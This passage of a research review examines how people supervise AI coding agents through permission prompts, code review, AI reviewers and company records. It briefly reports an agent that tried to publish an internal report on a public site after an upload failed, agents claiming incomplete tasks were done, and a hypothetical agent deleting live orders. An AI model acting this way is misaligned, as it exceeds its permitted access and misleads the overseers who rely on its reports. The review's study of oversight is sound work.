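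That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show that users catch by interrupting what they would have caught by approving each action. Someone who no longer approves actions has few other ways to control a running agent, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean more oversight. Experience here means time with the tool, so a senior engineer who has just installed it counts as new. The people who stayed for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

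Knowledge of the task seems to help when an agent runs into trouble. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge who made each decision and how expert the user seemed at the task. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. In sessions with problems such as errors or failed tests, users who seemed to be novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Novices achieved at least part of their goal in 60% of these sessions. Intermediate users did so in about 80%, and experts did no better.

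If a working knowledge of the subject is enough to steer an agent, companies may not need their scarcest people for that work. However, Anthropic measured whether users seemed to get what they wanted. Its strictest measure of success relied on evidence such as passing tests, saved work or a satisfied user, and the web shop's faulty discount would have met that standard. Deeper knowledge could still matter for faults that nobody notices during the session. The ratings may also overstate the value of expertise. The model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, and a session that goes badly can make anyone look less expert.

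### Actions that leave no trace in the diff

A diff shows only changes to the shared code, so it leaves out everything the agent did elsewhere. Suppose the web shop's agent is investigating the delivery charges and runs a command that deletes old orders from the live database. It then corrects the discount rule and submits a pull request. The diff contains one correct line, so even a careful reviewer would approve it. Reverting the change would restore the old rule but not the orders. An agent can also expose a password without changing any code, by reading a file and sending its contents to an outside service.

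Something similar nearly happened at Anthropic, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. Code review would have come too late, even if the reviewer had somehow learned of the upload.

Developers who review agents' code carefully don't necessarily check agents' actions carefully before approving them. Of the 105 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some developers granted even the riskiest permissions without close review. Across the whole sample, 21% often did so for reading passwords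 or other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or other outside services.

Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents weren't more careful either. Of this group, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who regularly inspected diffs did report looking more closely at several dangerous kinds of action, including destructive commands. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so in most cases a colleague would have little to check afterwards.

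Approving an action without close review is sometimes sensible, such as when an agent asks for the hundredth time to run the same harmless test. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they are being careless or using good judgement about routine commands.

Anthropic tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a kind of decline that Bainbridge's work on monitoring predicts. The participants were working in a practice project with nothing of their own to lose, so senior engineers on a live system might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was promoting an automated replacement.

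That replacement, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so most actions in those sessions no longer depend on a person's permission by default. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People pay more attention when an agent shows them a plan than when it asks for permission. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan usually arrives once, while requests to run commands can arrive dozens of times a day. Companies may therefore make better use of their engineers' judgement by having them review plans and setting automatic limits on individual commands.

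### Reading for what is missing and asking for proof

Reviewers can't find missing pieces by examining only the code that is there, so the usual method is to compare the change with the request. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 63% said they did this. The comparison is useful because 41% often saw agents report that a task was complete when parts were missing or broken. Fewer (56%) inspected diffs, and only 21% said they relied on another developer to check the code, so many of these changes may not have had an independent reviewer. However, about a third of respondents worked freelance or independently, so some would have had no colleague to ask.

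In the public projects that Cynthia and colleagues studied, core developers were somewhat stricter than peripheral ones. When they commented on an agent's pull request, they tended to leave more comments, and they edited 28.3% of the agents' accepted changes before merging, compared with 23.5% for peripheral developers. Among changes merged by the same person who had set the agent to work, core developers merged 11.2% without any automated checks and peripheral developers 19.1%. Part of this last gap may come from differences between projects, because in a project that has no automated checks, every change is merged without them, whoever merges it.

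Some developers trust passing tests too much. Several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees had trouble reviewing agents' code, and one shortcut they described was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. In the web shop, the discount was wrong even though both tests passed.

Other reviewers ask for more evidence when AI wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience, almost half of whom had reviewed code for more than seven years. The researchers asked how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed its automated tests, without any further explanation. These are the percentages who answered "likely" or "very likely":

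| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that should leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop was for restructuring, where the author promises that the program will behave exactly as before. Tests can confirm this only for the cases they cover, so the reviewer has to trust that the author thought about the rest. Reviewers were apparently less willing to trust an AI in this way. The survey probably exaggerates the difference, because the questions about human-written changes always came first and the questions about AI put more emphasis on human explanation.

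Reviewers also decide which pull requests to review. 66.5% wanted the tests to pass before they started on an AI-written change, and 56.9% wanted a clear description. Almost two-thirds would postpone or skip a change with a vague, generic description, and about half would do the same with a very large change that nobody had divided into parts. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that a poorly prepared submission leaves for its reviewer. Respondents suggested reducing it with evidence suited to the change, such as speed measurements for a performance improvement, or a trial run and a plan for undoing the change when it affects a database.

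More experienced reviewers weren't noticeably more suspicious of AI-written code than less experienced ones. A company may therefore be able to require everyone to ask for proof, even if it takes experience to judge it.

### Keeping up with changes and understanding them

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Although 83% reported that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. The task they most often described this way was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written.

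A November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering managers, found similar results for whole organisations. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents…* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe took part, though only 325 finished. Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Review had become slower since their organisation adopted AI, according to 38%, while 25% said it had become faster.

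The same survey suggests that manual review can be quite shallow. While 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system. A company could therefore report that humans review nearly all its AI-generated code, even if few of those reviewers would notice that "order total" includes delivery.

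Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. Most respondents also reported manual checks, so this doesn't mean that nearly half had given up human review. When asked who would be accountable if one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it, 48% named the person who had requested the change and only 14% named the person who had approved it.

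CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the LeadDev survey. It stands to gain if customers believe that people can't keep up or worry about agents checking their own work. Osmani gives a similar warning about CodeRabbit's other research. The survey's exact percentages deserve less confidence than its general finding, which university research supports. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 77.8% of respondents also reported more pull requests to review.

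University surveys also have weaknesses. Wu and colleagues recruited only people who currently use agents, which leaves out anyone who tried them and gave up. They discarded most of their 583 submissions, many of which looked careless, duplicated or automated. Some bad answers may have remained. The largest group in their sample had three to five years of programming experience, so the sample wasn't especially senior.

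Even honest and experienced developers can misjudge their own work. Huang and colleagues cite a trial in which open-source developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. They may be just as wrong about how carefully they review or how many faults they catch. Companies could check these impressions against their records, but only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations tracked the faults that reached customers, and 24% said they didn't measure code review at all.

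## Controlled experiments: whether reviewers find the faults

Researchers can count the faults reviewers miss by planting the faults themselves. A survey can't do this, because reviewers can't report faults they missed. The researchers compare reviewers' **detection rates** under different conditions, such as with a short change or a long one. A detection rate is the number of known faults a reviewer reports, divided by the number in the code. If the web shop's discount change contained ten known faults and a reviewer reported four, the rate would be 40%.

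The detection rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers choose, so a figure from one experiment doesn't carry over to other code. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable. The rate also ignores false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every line would score 100% without distinguishing faulty code from correct code.

### What people find in ordinary code

People find a much smaller share of the faults when a change is large. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, report on 50 people, 46 of them professionals, who reviewed one small and two larger changes to a text editor:

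| | Small change | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code shown | 31 | 233 and 490 |
| Known faults | 3 | 10 and 9 |
| Average detection rate | 59% | 35% |
| Detection rate for swapped values | 76% | 32 to 40% |
| Faults found per hour | 15.7 | 9.5 |

In a swapped-values fault, the code passes two values in the wrong order, as if the web shop took 100 per cent off every order of €10 or more. This type of fault allows the fairest comparison because both the small change and the longest one contained it. Tiredness could explain part of the drop, since everyone reviewed the small change first, but it probably wasn't the main cause. Reviewers found the swapped values in the longest change about as often when it came last as when it came second.

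Some faults, such as the web shop's "order total" fault, can't be seen by looking at only one part of the code. Baum and colleagues expected that finding these scattered faults would depend on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. They measured it by having people memorise letters while doing sums. People who remembered more letters tended to find more of the scattered faults, though the correlation was modest (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match). For all other faults, the correlation was practically zero.

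Reviewers also find fewer faults in the later files of a change. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan and colleagues had 106 people, 72 of them practitioners, review a change whose files appeared in different orders. Reviewers were 64% more likely to find a fault in the first file than one in the last. Plausible reasons are that attention declines during a review and that the early files use up working memory. GitHub lists files alphabetically by default, so a file's name can affect whether reviewers notice a fault in it.

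Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any one file received a comment by about 8.7%, or roughly 60% for ten extra files. The effect on quality was much smaller. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest bug-fix rate, lower than very small ones, so splitting work into smaller pieces may stop helping at some point. These are records of ordinary work, in which difficult code may receive both more comments and more bug fixes, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments.

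Reviewers can miss security faults even in a small program. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and nobody found all seven. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have found more because they flagged code more readily, which would take up a team's time in everyday work.

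### Whether experienced reviewers find more

If senior engineers are the main safeguard, they should find more faults than other people. Experiments provide little evidence that they do when seniority is measured in years of experience.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in small programs and recruited 29 developers with between 3 and 35 years of programming experience. Developers who reviewed without help found a median of 50% of the problems. Years of experience didn't predict whether a reviewer would find a given problem, but ten more years was associated with about a quarter of a point more confidence on a five-point scale. A company that relies on how confident its senior engineers sound could therefore overestimate how many problems they catch.

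In Baum and colleagues' study, developers with more professional experience found somewhat more faults (a correlation of 0.24), but the time they spent on the reviews was a better predictor (0.35). Once the researchers accounted for time, experience added too little to be included in their statistical model. Developers who were reviewing code more often at the time of the study were better at finding scattered faults.

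Security reviews show a similar pattern. The more experienced of the 30 developers who checked the web application weren't necessarily more accurate. In another experiment, on code that failed to check users' input properly, how often participants reviewed code influenced whether they noticed the vulnerability. Sixty participants still couldn't find it after the researchers warned them it was there.

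These results weaken the case for choosing reviewers by years in the job, but they hardly test the case for choosing people who know the system. None of Baum and colleagues' participants had ever contributed to the text editor. Tufano and colleagues deliberately picked programs that needed no specialist knowledge, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. This put the participants on an equal footing, but it also removed the advantage that supporters of senior review care about most, which is knowledge of a particular system and its past problems.

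The samples also contained few beginners. Of Baum and colleagues' 50 participants, 40 had worked as developers for at least three years. If reviewers get much better at finding faults in their first two or three years and then level off, an experiment like this would miss most of the improvement. That improvement would still matter to a company deciding whether a recent graduate may approve an agent's changes alone.

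### What an AI review does to the person who reads it

Many reviewers now open a pull request and find that an AI reviewer has already commented on it. Tufano and colleagues tested how this affects people's own reviews. They asked each developer to review three different programs, and 18 of the 29 completed all three. One review started from nothing, one from a review by GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and one from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had compiled themselves but presented as the work of an AI:

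| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Average number of problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review made the final reviews longer but no better at catching the planted problems. Two experienced developers who hadn't taken part rated how serious each problem was on a scale from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, and the additional ones GPT-4 raised averaged only 1.6. In one case GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already fairly easy to follow. It also missed a serious error, the use of base 8 instead of base 16 in a program that converts numbers between formats.

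On average, GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems. If reviewers had kept those and searched the rest of the code as well as people did without help, the final reviews would have contained about 70%, assuming that people and GPT-4 missed problems independently. The final reviews contained only 50% because the reviewers found hardly any planted problems that GPT-4 had missed.

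One explanation is that GPT-4 caught mainly the problems that people would have caught anyway. Tufano and colleagues give more weight to a second explanation, that the AI's comments steered people's attention. When reviewers started from GPT-4's review, they concentrated on the places it had marked. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 when they reviewed without help. Several people who read the same AI review may therefore be a weaker check than one would expect from their number, because they tend to look in the same places.

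The AI reviews saved no time, even when they were complete and correct, because people still had to read each comment and compare it with the code. The apparent increase in time and the small differences in confidence could both be due to chance.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before reading the AI's. This should keep their search independent, but the experiment didn't test this order, and it wouldn't save time. A team under pressure may prefer to read the AI's comments first, but that did no better than unaided review in the experiment.

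The experiment was small, with 24 reviews for each condition, and most of the planted problems concerned maintainability rather than wrong behaviour. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. A newer AI reviewer would probably list more of the serious problems, and the reviews that started from the complete list show that people will report correct findings they are given. But that list contained no false findings, so the results don't show how well people would notice mistakes in a review that is nearly always right.

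*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers from October, cites these findings as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. It also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many of the automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average.

### When reviewers believe an AI wrote the code

Reviewers may also behave differently because they believe an agent wrote a change. To isolate the effect of this belief, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for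 others, so code quality couldn't explain a difference in how they reviewed it.

The researchers measured how long people's eyes rested on a passage and how far they jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Participants looked longer at code with the AI label, and the difference was greatest for complex code. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage, but the label made little difference on a simpler passage of two to five lines. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, so by this measure people read the labelled code no more closely.

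Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they didn't score whether anyone found them. The extra time may have helped reviewers find faults. In an earlier eye-tracking study they cite, people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults, and time was the best predictor in Baum and colleagues' experiment. But people may also look longer because they are confused. Khojah and colleagues' study shows that an AI label changes how people review, but not whether it helps them find more faults.

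In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had reviewed all the code the same way. The other 12 had looked for different things in the labelled code. Those with more trust in AI concentrated on style and consistency because they expected its logic to be sound, while those with less trust checked the logic. In the web shop, a more trusting reviewer might correct a variable's name in the discount code without checking what the variable contains.

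The labels also showed the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it. Some treated it as a requirement and went back and forth to check whether the code met it. Others read it first to understand what the code was for. This supports Osmani's suggestion of attaching a record of the agent's work to each pull request, but reviewers can use an instruction only to find mismatches with what someone wrote down. "Ten per cent off every order of €100 or more" doesn't cover delivery, so a reviewer could compare it with the faulty code and find no mismatch.

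Concern about misplaced confidence goes back to a 2023 experiment on writing code, in which Perry and colleagues found that people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Today's agents work very differently from that assistant, so the result is weak evidence of how secure their code is. The later experiments on review had more mixed results on confidence. Tufano and colleagues' reviewers didn't become significantly more confident when they had an AI's help. Many of Khojah and colleagues' participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they had read it for longer.

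### From an hour of review to months of it

These experiments took an hour or two of each person's time, while a senior engineer may review agents' changes every day for years. Some of the differences make reviewers look better in an experiment than they would be at work. Participants know that someone is watching and have no other work to do during the experiment. They also see far more faults than usual, and one of Baum and colleagues' participants said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad."

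Researchers plant faults densely because an experiment with a realistic fault rate would have to be enormous. If one change in 50 contained a serious fault, reviewers would have to examine 5,000 changes to encounter 100 serious faults. At ten minutes per change, that would take more than 800 hours, while Tufano and colleagues recorded a little over 50 hours of review. If reviewers become complacent when faults are rare, a 50% detection rate in an experiment could overestimate the share of faults caught by a team whose agents usually get things right.

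Knowing the code helps reviewers find faults. Engineers who review the same system for months learn what its parts do and where it tends to break, while participants in an experiment see the code for the first time. An hour-long session can't show whether this learning outweighs the effects of boredom and fatigue.

Reviewers' performance seemed to decline even within Baum and colleagues' experiment. Participants spent an average of 30 minutes on the first of the larger changes and 21 on the second, and the average number of faults they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. The time dropped less among developers who took part in a quiet room at their own company than among those who took part online, so low motivation may have been as important as tiredness. A further 37 people gave up during the larger reviews. On average, they had done worse on the small change than those who finished, so the published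 detection rates are probably higher than they would have been if everyone had finished.

None of these experiments compared senior and junior reviewers on agent-written code or varied how many changes a person had to review in a day, so two of the main claims about senior oversight were not directly tested. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, came closest to testing pressure at work by labelling the same patches as high or low priority. Their 37 participants put more visual effort into the high-priority patches and rated them as better code, but were no more or less willing to accept them. All the participants were students, and part of the paper's methods section appears to describe a different experiment, so the result needs repeating before a company relies on it.

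Records from real projects cover longer periods than experiments do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects and found that, between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. The share of these other changes that received a human review stayed at about 80%. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, as the paper suggests, but they may also have had cleaner code to review or left routine comments to AI reviewers. Comment counts can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows how many faults the code contained.

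A company could test whether its own reviewers find faults by planting a few in ordinary changes over several months, recording who notices them, and removing any missed ones before release. The engineers would be reviewing code they know under their usual workload, and the company could compare senior with junior staff and busy weeks with quiet ones.

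## One company's records: what happened to review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026, revised November 2026) examines one software company's records from January 2024, before most of its developers used AI, to April 2026. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

The company, which the researchers agreed not to name, has several hundred engineers and sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineering staff to double their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. Developers could use commercial AI tools without a spending limit, and the monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By then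 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-created, up from almost none before the order.

Output did roughly double. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

### Each developer before and after AI

Early adopters of AI were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect. He and his co-authors instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after they first used an AI tool, and adjusted for how much output changed over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 (1.5 times as many) while those colleagues went from 20 to 24 (1.2 times), the estimated gain from AI would be 25%, because 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25.

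This assumes that without AI both groups would have changed at the same rate. Nobody can check that directly, but adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which makes the assumption more plausible.

A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. After strict adjustment for company-wide changes, AI accounted for output about 1.5 times as high by April 2026, which explains much of the doubling but not all of it. This estimate is uncertain because the average gain after adoption ranged from 14% to 45% depending on the statistical method, and the gain was not statistically significant at the usual level under two of the stricter methods. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and the heaviest users may have been people whose output was about to rise anyway. Whatever the cause,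 reviewers had more pull requests to handle.

He and colleagues found no sign that people had inflated the count to meet the official target, which is most easily done by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than maintenance, so the added work wasn't mainly routine. The exact mix is less certain because the researchers sorted pull requests partly by their titles, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do. They also couldn't tell how much of the added code was useful.

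The gain was much smaller in old code. In repositories (collections of the company's software files) created since 2022, output rose by about 44% after adoption. In older ones it rose by about 12%, too little to distinguish from no change. He and colleagues don't establish why. One possible explanation is that old code depends on more undocumented decisions. The developers whom Huang and colleagues surveyed also considered agents poor at fitting new code into existing systems. A company with mostly old software may gain less from its agents, and its reviewers may face less pressure.

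Output rose by similar proportions at every engineering grade, from ordinary to principal, so senior engineers were submitting more changes of their own while there were also more changes from colleagues to review.

### Where the extra pull requests went

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Since output per developer had doubled, the number of active developers must also have grown by about half. The company thus added reviewers about as fast as developers, but each reviewer still had twice as many pull requests. The changes were also longer on average, so the number of lines per reviewer rose to roughly 2.4 times its earlier level.

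The company met the extra demand mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Silent approvals stayed near 50%, which looks stable until one allows for the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310:

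| Most thorough human review received | Of 100 earlier pull requests | Of 310 later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests without a substantive review therefore rose from 61 to 245. This calculation is only illustrative, because the published figures don't all use the same baseline. Among merged pull requests, for example, the share with a substantive review fell from a peak of about 48%.

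The number of substantive reviews still rose by two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout the period, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Engineers at this company apparently had a fairly fixed capacity for commented reviews, and nearly all the growth happened outside those reviews.

Three commented reviews a month is not many, so a lack of time can't be the whole explanation for most reviewers. A few people reviewed far more than the rest. The published figures don't show whether those few were senior engineers, or whether the silent approvals came from people who knew the code well.

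The drop in substantive reviews may overstate how much less attention people paid, because AI reviewers may have taken over some routine comments. About 260 of the 310 pull requests in the example had an AI review, compared with 19 of the original 100. Up to 50 of the 310 may have had no review from a person or an AI. How well AI review makes up for the missing human review depends on which faults it catches, which these records can't show.

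Some of the decline was also deliberate. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The study by He and colleagues reports review trends for the company as a whole, with no similar company for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of overloaded reviewers from the effect of this policy.

Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written changes more than other changes. An AI-labelled pull request was about as likely to get a human review as an unlabelled one of similar size by the same author in the same month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar pattern in open-source projects. The share of pull requests reviewed by people there was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI pull requests, but the gap disappeared once the analysis gave each contributor equal weight,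 which suggests a few prolific contributors were responsible for it. In both cases, how much people submitted seems to have mattered more than whether AI wrote it.

### A shorter queue without faster review

During 2025, as volume grew, the slowest tenth of pull requests took increasingly long to go from first commit to merge. The threshold for that slowest tenth peaked at about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. A manager looking only at waiting times could have mistaken that fall for a sign that the problem was solved.

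For pull requests with a substantive human review, the same threshold rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. Careful review had not become faster. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through it and more took a quicker route.

After the order to double output, AI-labelled changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than similar unlabelled changes by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He et al. interpret this as reviewers engaging more without more being fixed.

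That may be right, but the measured time includes hours when nobody was looking at the change. Busy reviewers might have taken longer to come back to it. The extra time could also reflect harder tasks, since the company applied the label itself and the researchers could adjust only for size, author and month. And more time doesn't necessarily mean closer reading, as Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment showed.

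### What stable reverts can and can't rule out

The company releases every merged change automatically, with no later approval step to catch faulty ones. If the thinner review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, developers should have reverted a larger share of changes within days. That share didn't rise, and may have fallen slightly. Developers reverted AI-labelled changes a little less often than others, though they may have given AI the safer tasks.

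The merge rate, the share of pull requests that get merged, also stayed essentially flat. This is only weak evidence that quality held up, because the rate could also have stayed flat if the changes got worse and reviewers rejected fewer of the bad ones.

The researchers also checked how often an author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging a change. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes, but authors also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. More faults in the AI-labelled changes could explain the extra fixes but not the extra features, so it is more likely that authors were busier in general after those changes. The test is imprecise because 45.5% of all changes had a fix from the same author within a week, perhaps often for an unrelated problem. It also misses fixes by colleagues.

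Together these results are evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Customers may still have met more faults than before, because the same share of a larger total is a larger number. If developers reverted 2 of every 100 pull requests both before and after, the web shop would go from 2 reverts to about 6 as its volume tripled. At the company, reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 with AI use, less than pull requests did.

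Reverts also account for only a small part of fault repair. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReDef*, examined 22 large C and C++ projects and found that reverts made up about 13% of all changes related to fixes. Developers repaired most faults by writing new code. They also revert some changes for reasons unrelated to faults, such as when a better version has replaced the change. Nam and colleagues discarded about half of the reverted changes they first collected, mostly because developers hadn't made clear why they reverted them.

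Bug fixes are harder to interpret. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6 times with AI use, faster than pull requests as a whole. Agents may have introduced more bugs, or they may have made it easy to fix old ones that nobody had found time for. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell which.

Measures of this kind can contradict one another even for a single agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that bug fixes became a larger share of changes in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code, which looks like a decline in quality. But when a person fixed a bug, the previous change to that file was AI-written only a third as often as expected from the AI's share of the work. By that measure, the AI's code looks better than people's. A company that chose one of these measures in advance could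 reach either conclusion, depending on which it chose.

Some faults also take longer to surface than the study lasted. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) traced faults in 16 open-source projects. Developers fixed many on the day they appeared. Among those that lasted longer than a day, the most common lifetimes were 256 to 512 days in the Java projects and 128 to 256 days in the Python ones. At the company, the AI-written share rose fastest after November 2025 and the records stop in April 2026, so most of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the researchers measured its quality.

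Code can also become harder to maintain without having a fault that would lead someone to revert it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a similar before-and-after method on 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, by March 2025. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the speedup disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases persisted. The agents were much weaker than today's and half of the projects had no more than three contributors, so these percentages are unlikely to carry over to the company. The result does show that a project can accumulate problems that merge and revert rates don't reflect.

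The company's records don't cover outages, and they can't show whether its engineers still understand their own software. People who approve 146 changes without comment may remember less about the system than people who discussed them, and this might not become apparent until something breaks that the agents can't repair.

But less human review doesn't automatically mean more faults. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated a well-known study that had linked weak review to faults after release. It used that study's data on Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and added data from Google's Chrome browser. Measures of review did not reliably predict faults. A component's size and history of faults predicted them better. However, people wrote this code, and Chrome's rules required a review of every change, so the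 findings don't show what happens when almost a third of changes go live without any human review.

### Measures that would have revealed the shift

The company's official measure recorded a success, and the usual supporting figures would have raised little alarm. By spring 2026 output had doubled, the queue was shorter than at its peak and reverts were steady. The change in review becomes visible only when a company also tracks who reviews its changes and how thoroughly:

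| What to track | A way to count it | Change at this company |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Pull requests per developer per month | Doubled |
| Load | Pull requests per reviewer | Doubled |
| Human coverage | Share with at least one human review | Down from 89% to 68% |
| AI coverage | Share with an AI review | Up from 19% to 84% |
| Depth | Share with a substantive review | Down from 39% to 21% |

He and colleagues advise companies to watch waiting times, the length of the review queue, and reverts or incidents, rather than managing by the number of merged pull requests alone. It helps to report waiting times separately for changes with and without substantive review, because the combined figure hid the continuing delay at this company.

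Depth is the hardest of these to measure, partly because reviewers can easily leave empty comments, especially once a manager sets a comment target. Krutauz and colleagues also used reading speed, counting a review as rushed if it went faster than 200 lines an hour. By that standard, the company's median pull request of 61 lines needs about 18 minutes, up from about 10 for the earlier median of 35. Timestamps can't show whether the reviewer was reading, but approving 500 lines within two minutes of opening them suggests a shallow review.

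Company-wide averages also don't show which changes people skipped. The company was sensible to skip review if the 99 unreviewed pull requests in the example were corrections to help pages, but if they included price calculations and access controls, it had removed a human check where many engineers most want one. A company that sorts its changes by risk can calculate coverage and depth for each level, then let coverage fall for minor changes while keeping it near 100% for dangerous ones.

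None of these counts measures how many faults the reviewers missed. To estimate that, a company could pick 20 changes at random each month from those approved without comment and have an engineer who knows the system review them again from scratch. If the second reviews regularly found serious faults, a steady revert rate would not be reassuring.

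## Records from many companies: whether review limits what gets shipped

The company whose reviews thinned had ordered its engineers to double their output, so other companies may have reacted differently. Records from many companies can show what is typical and help determine whether slow review or something else limits the software that customers receive.

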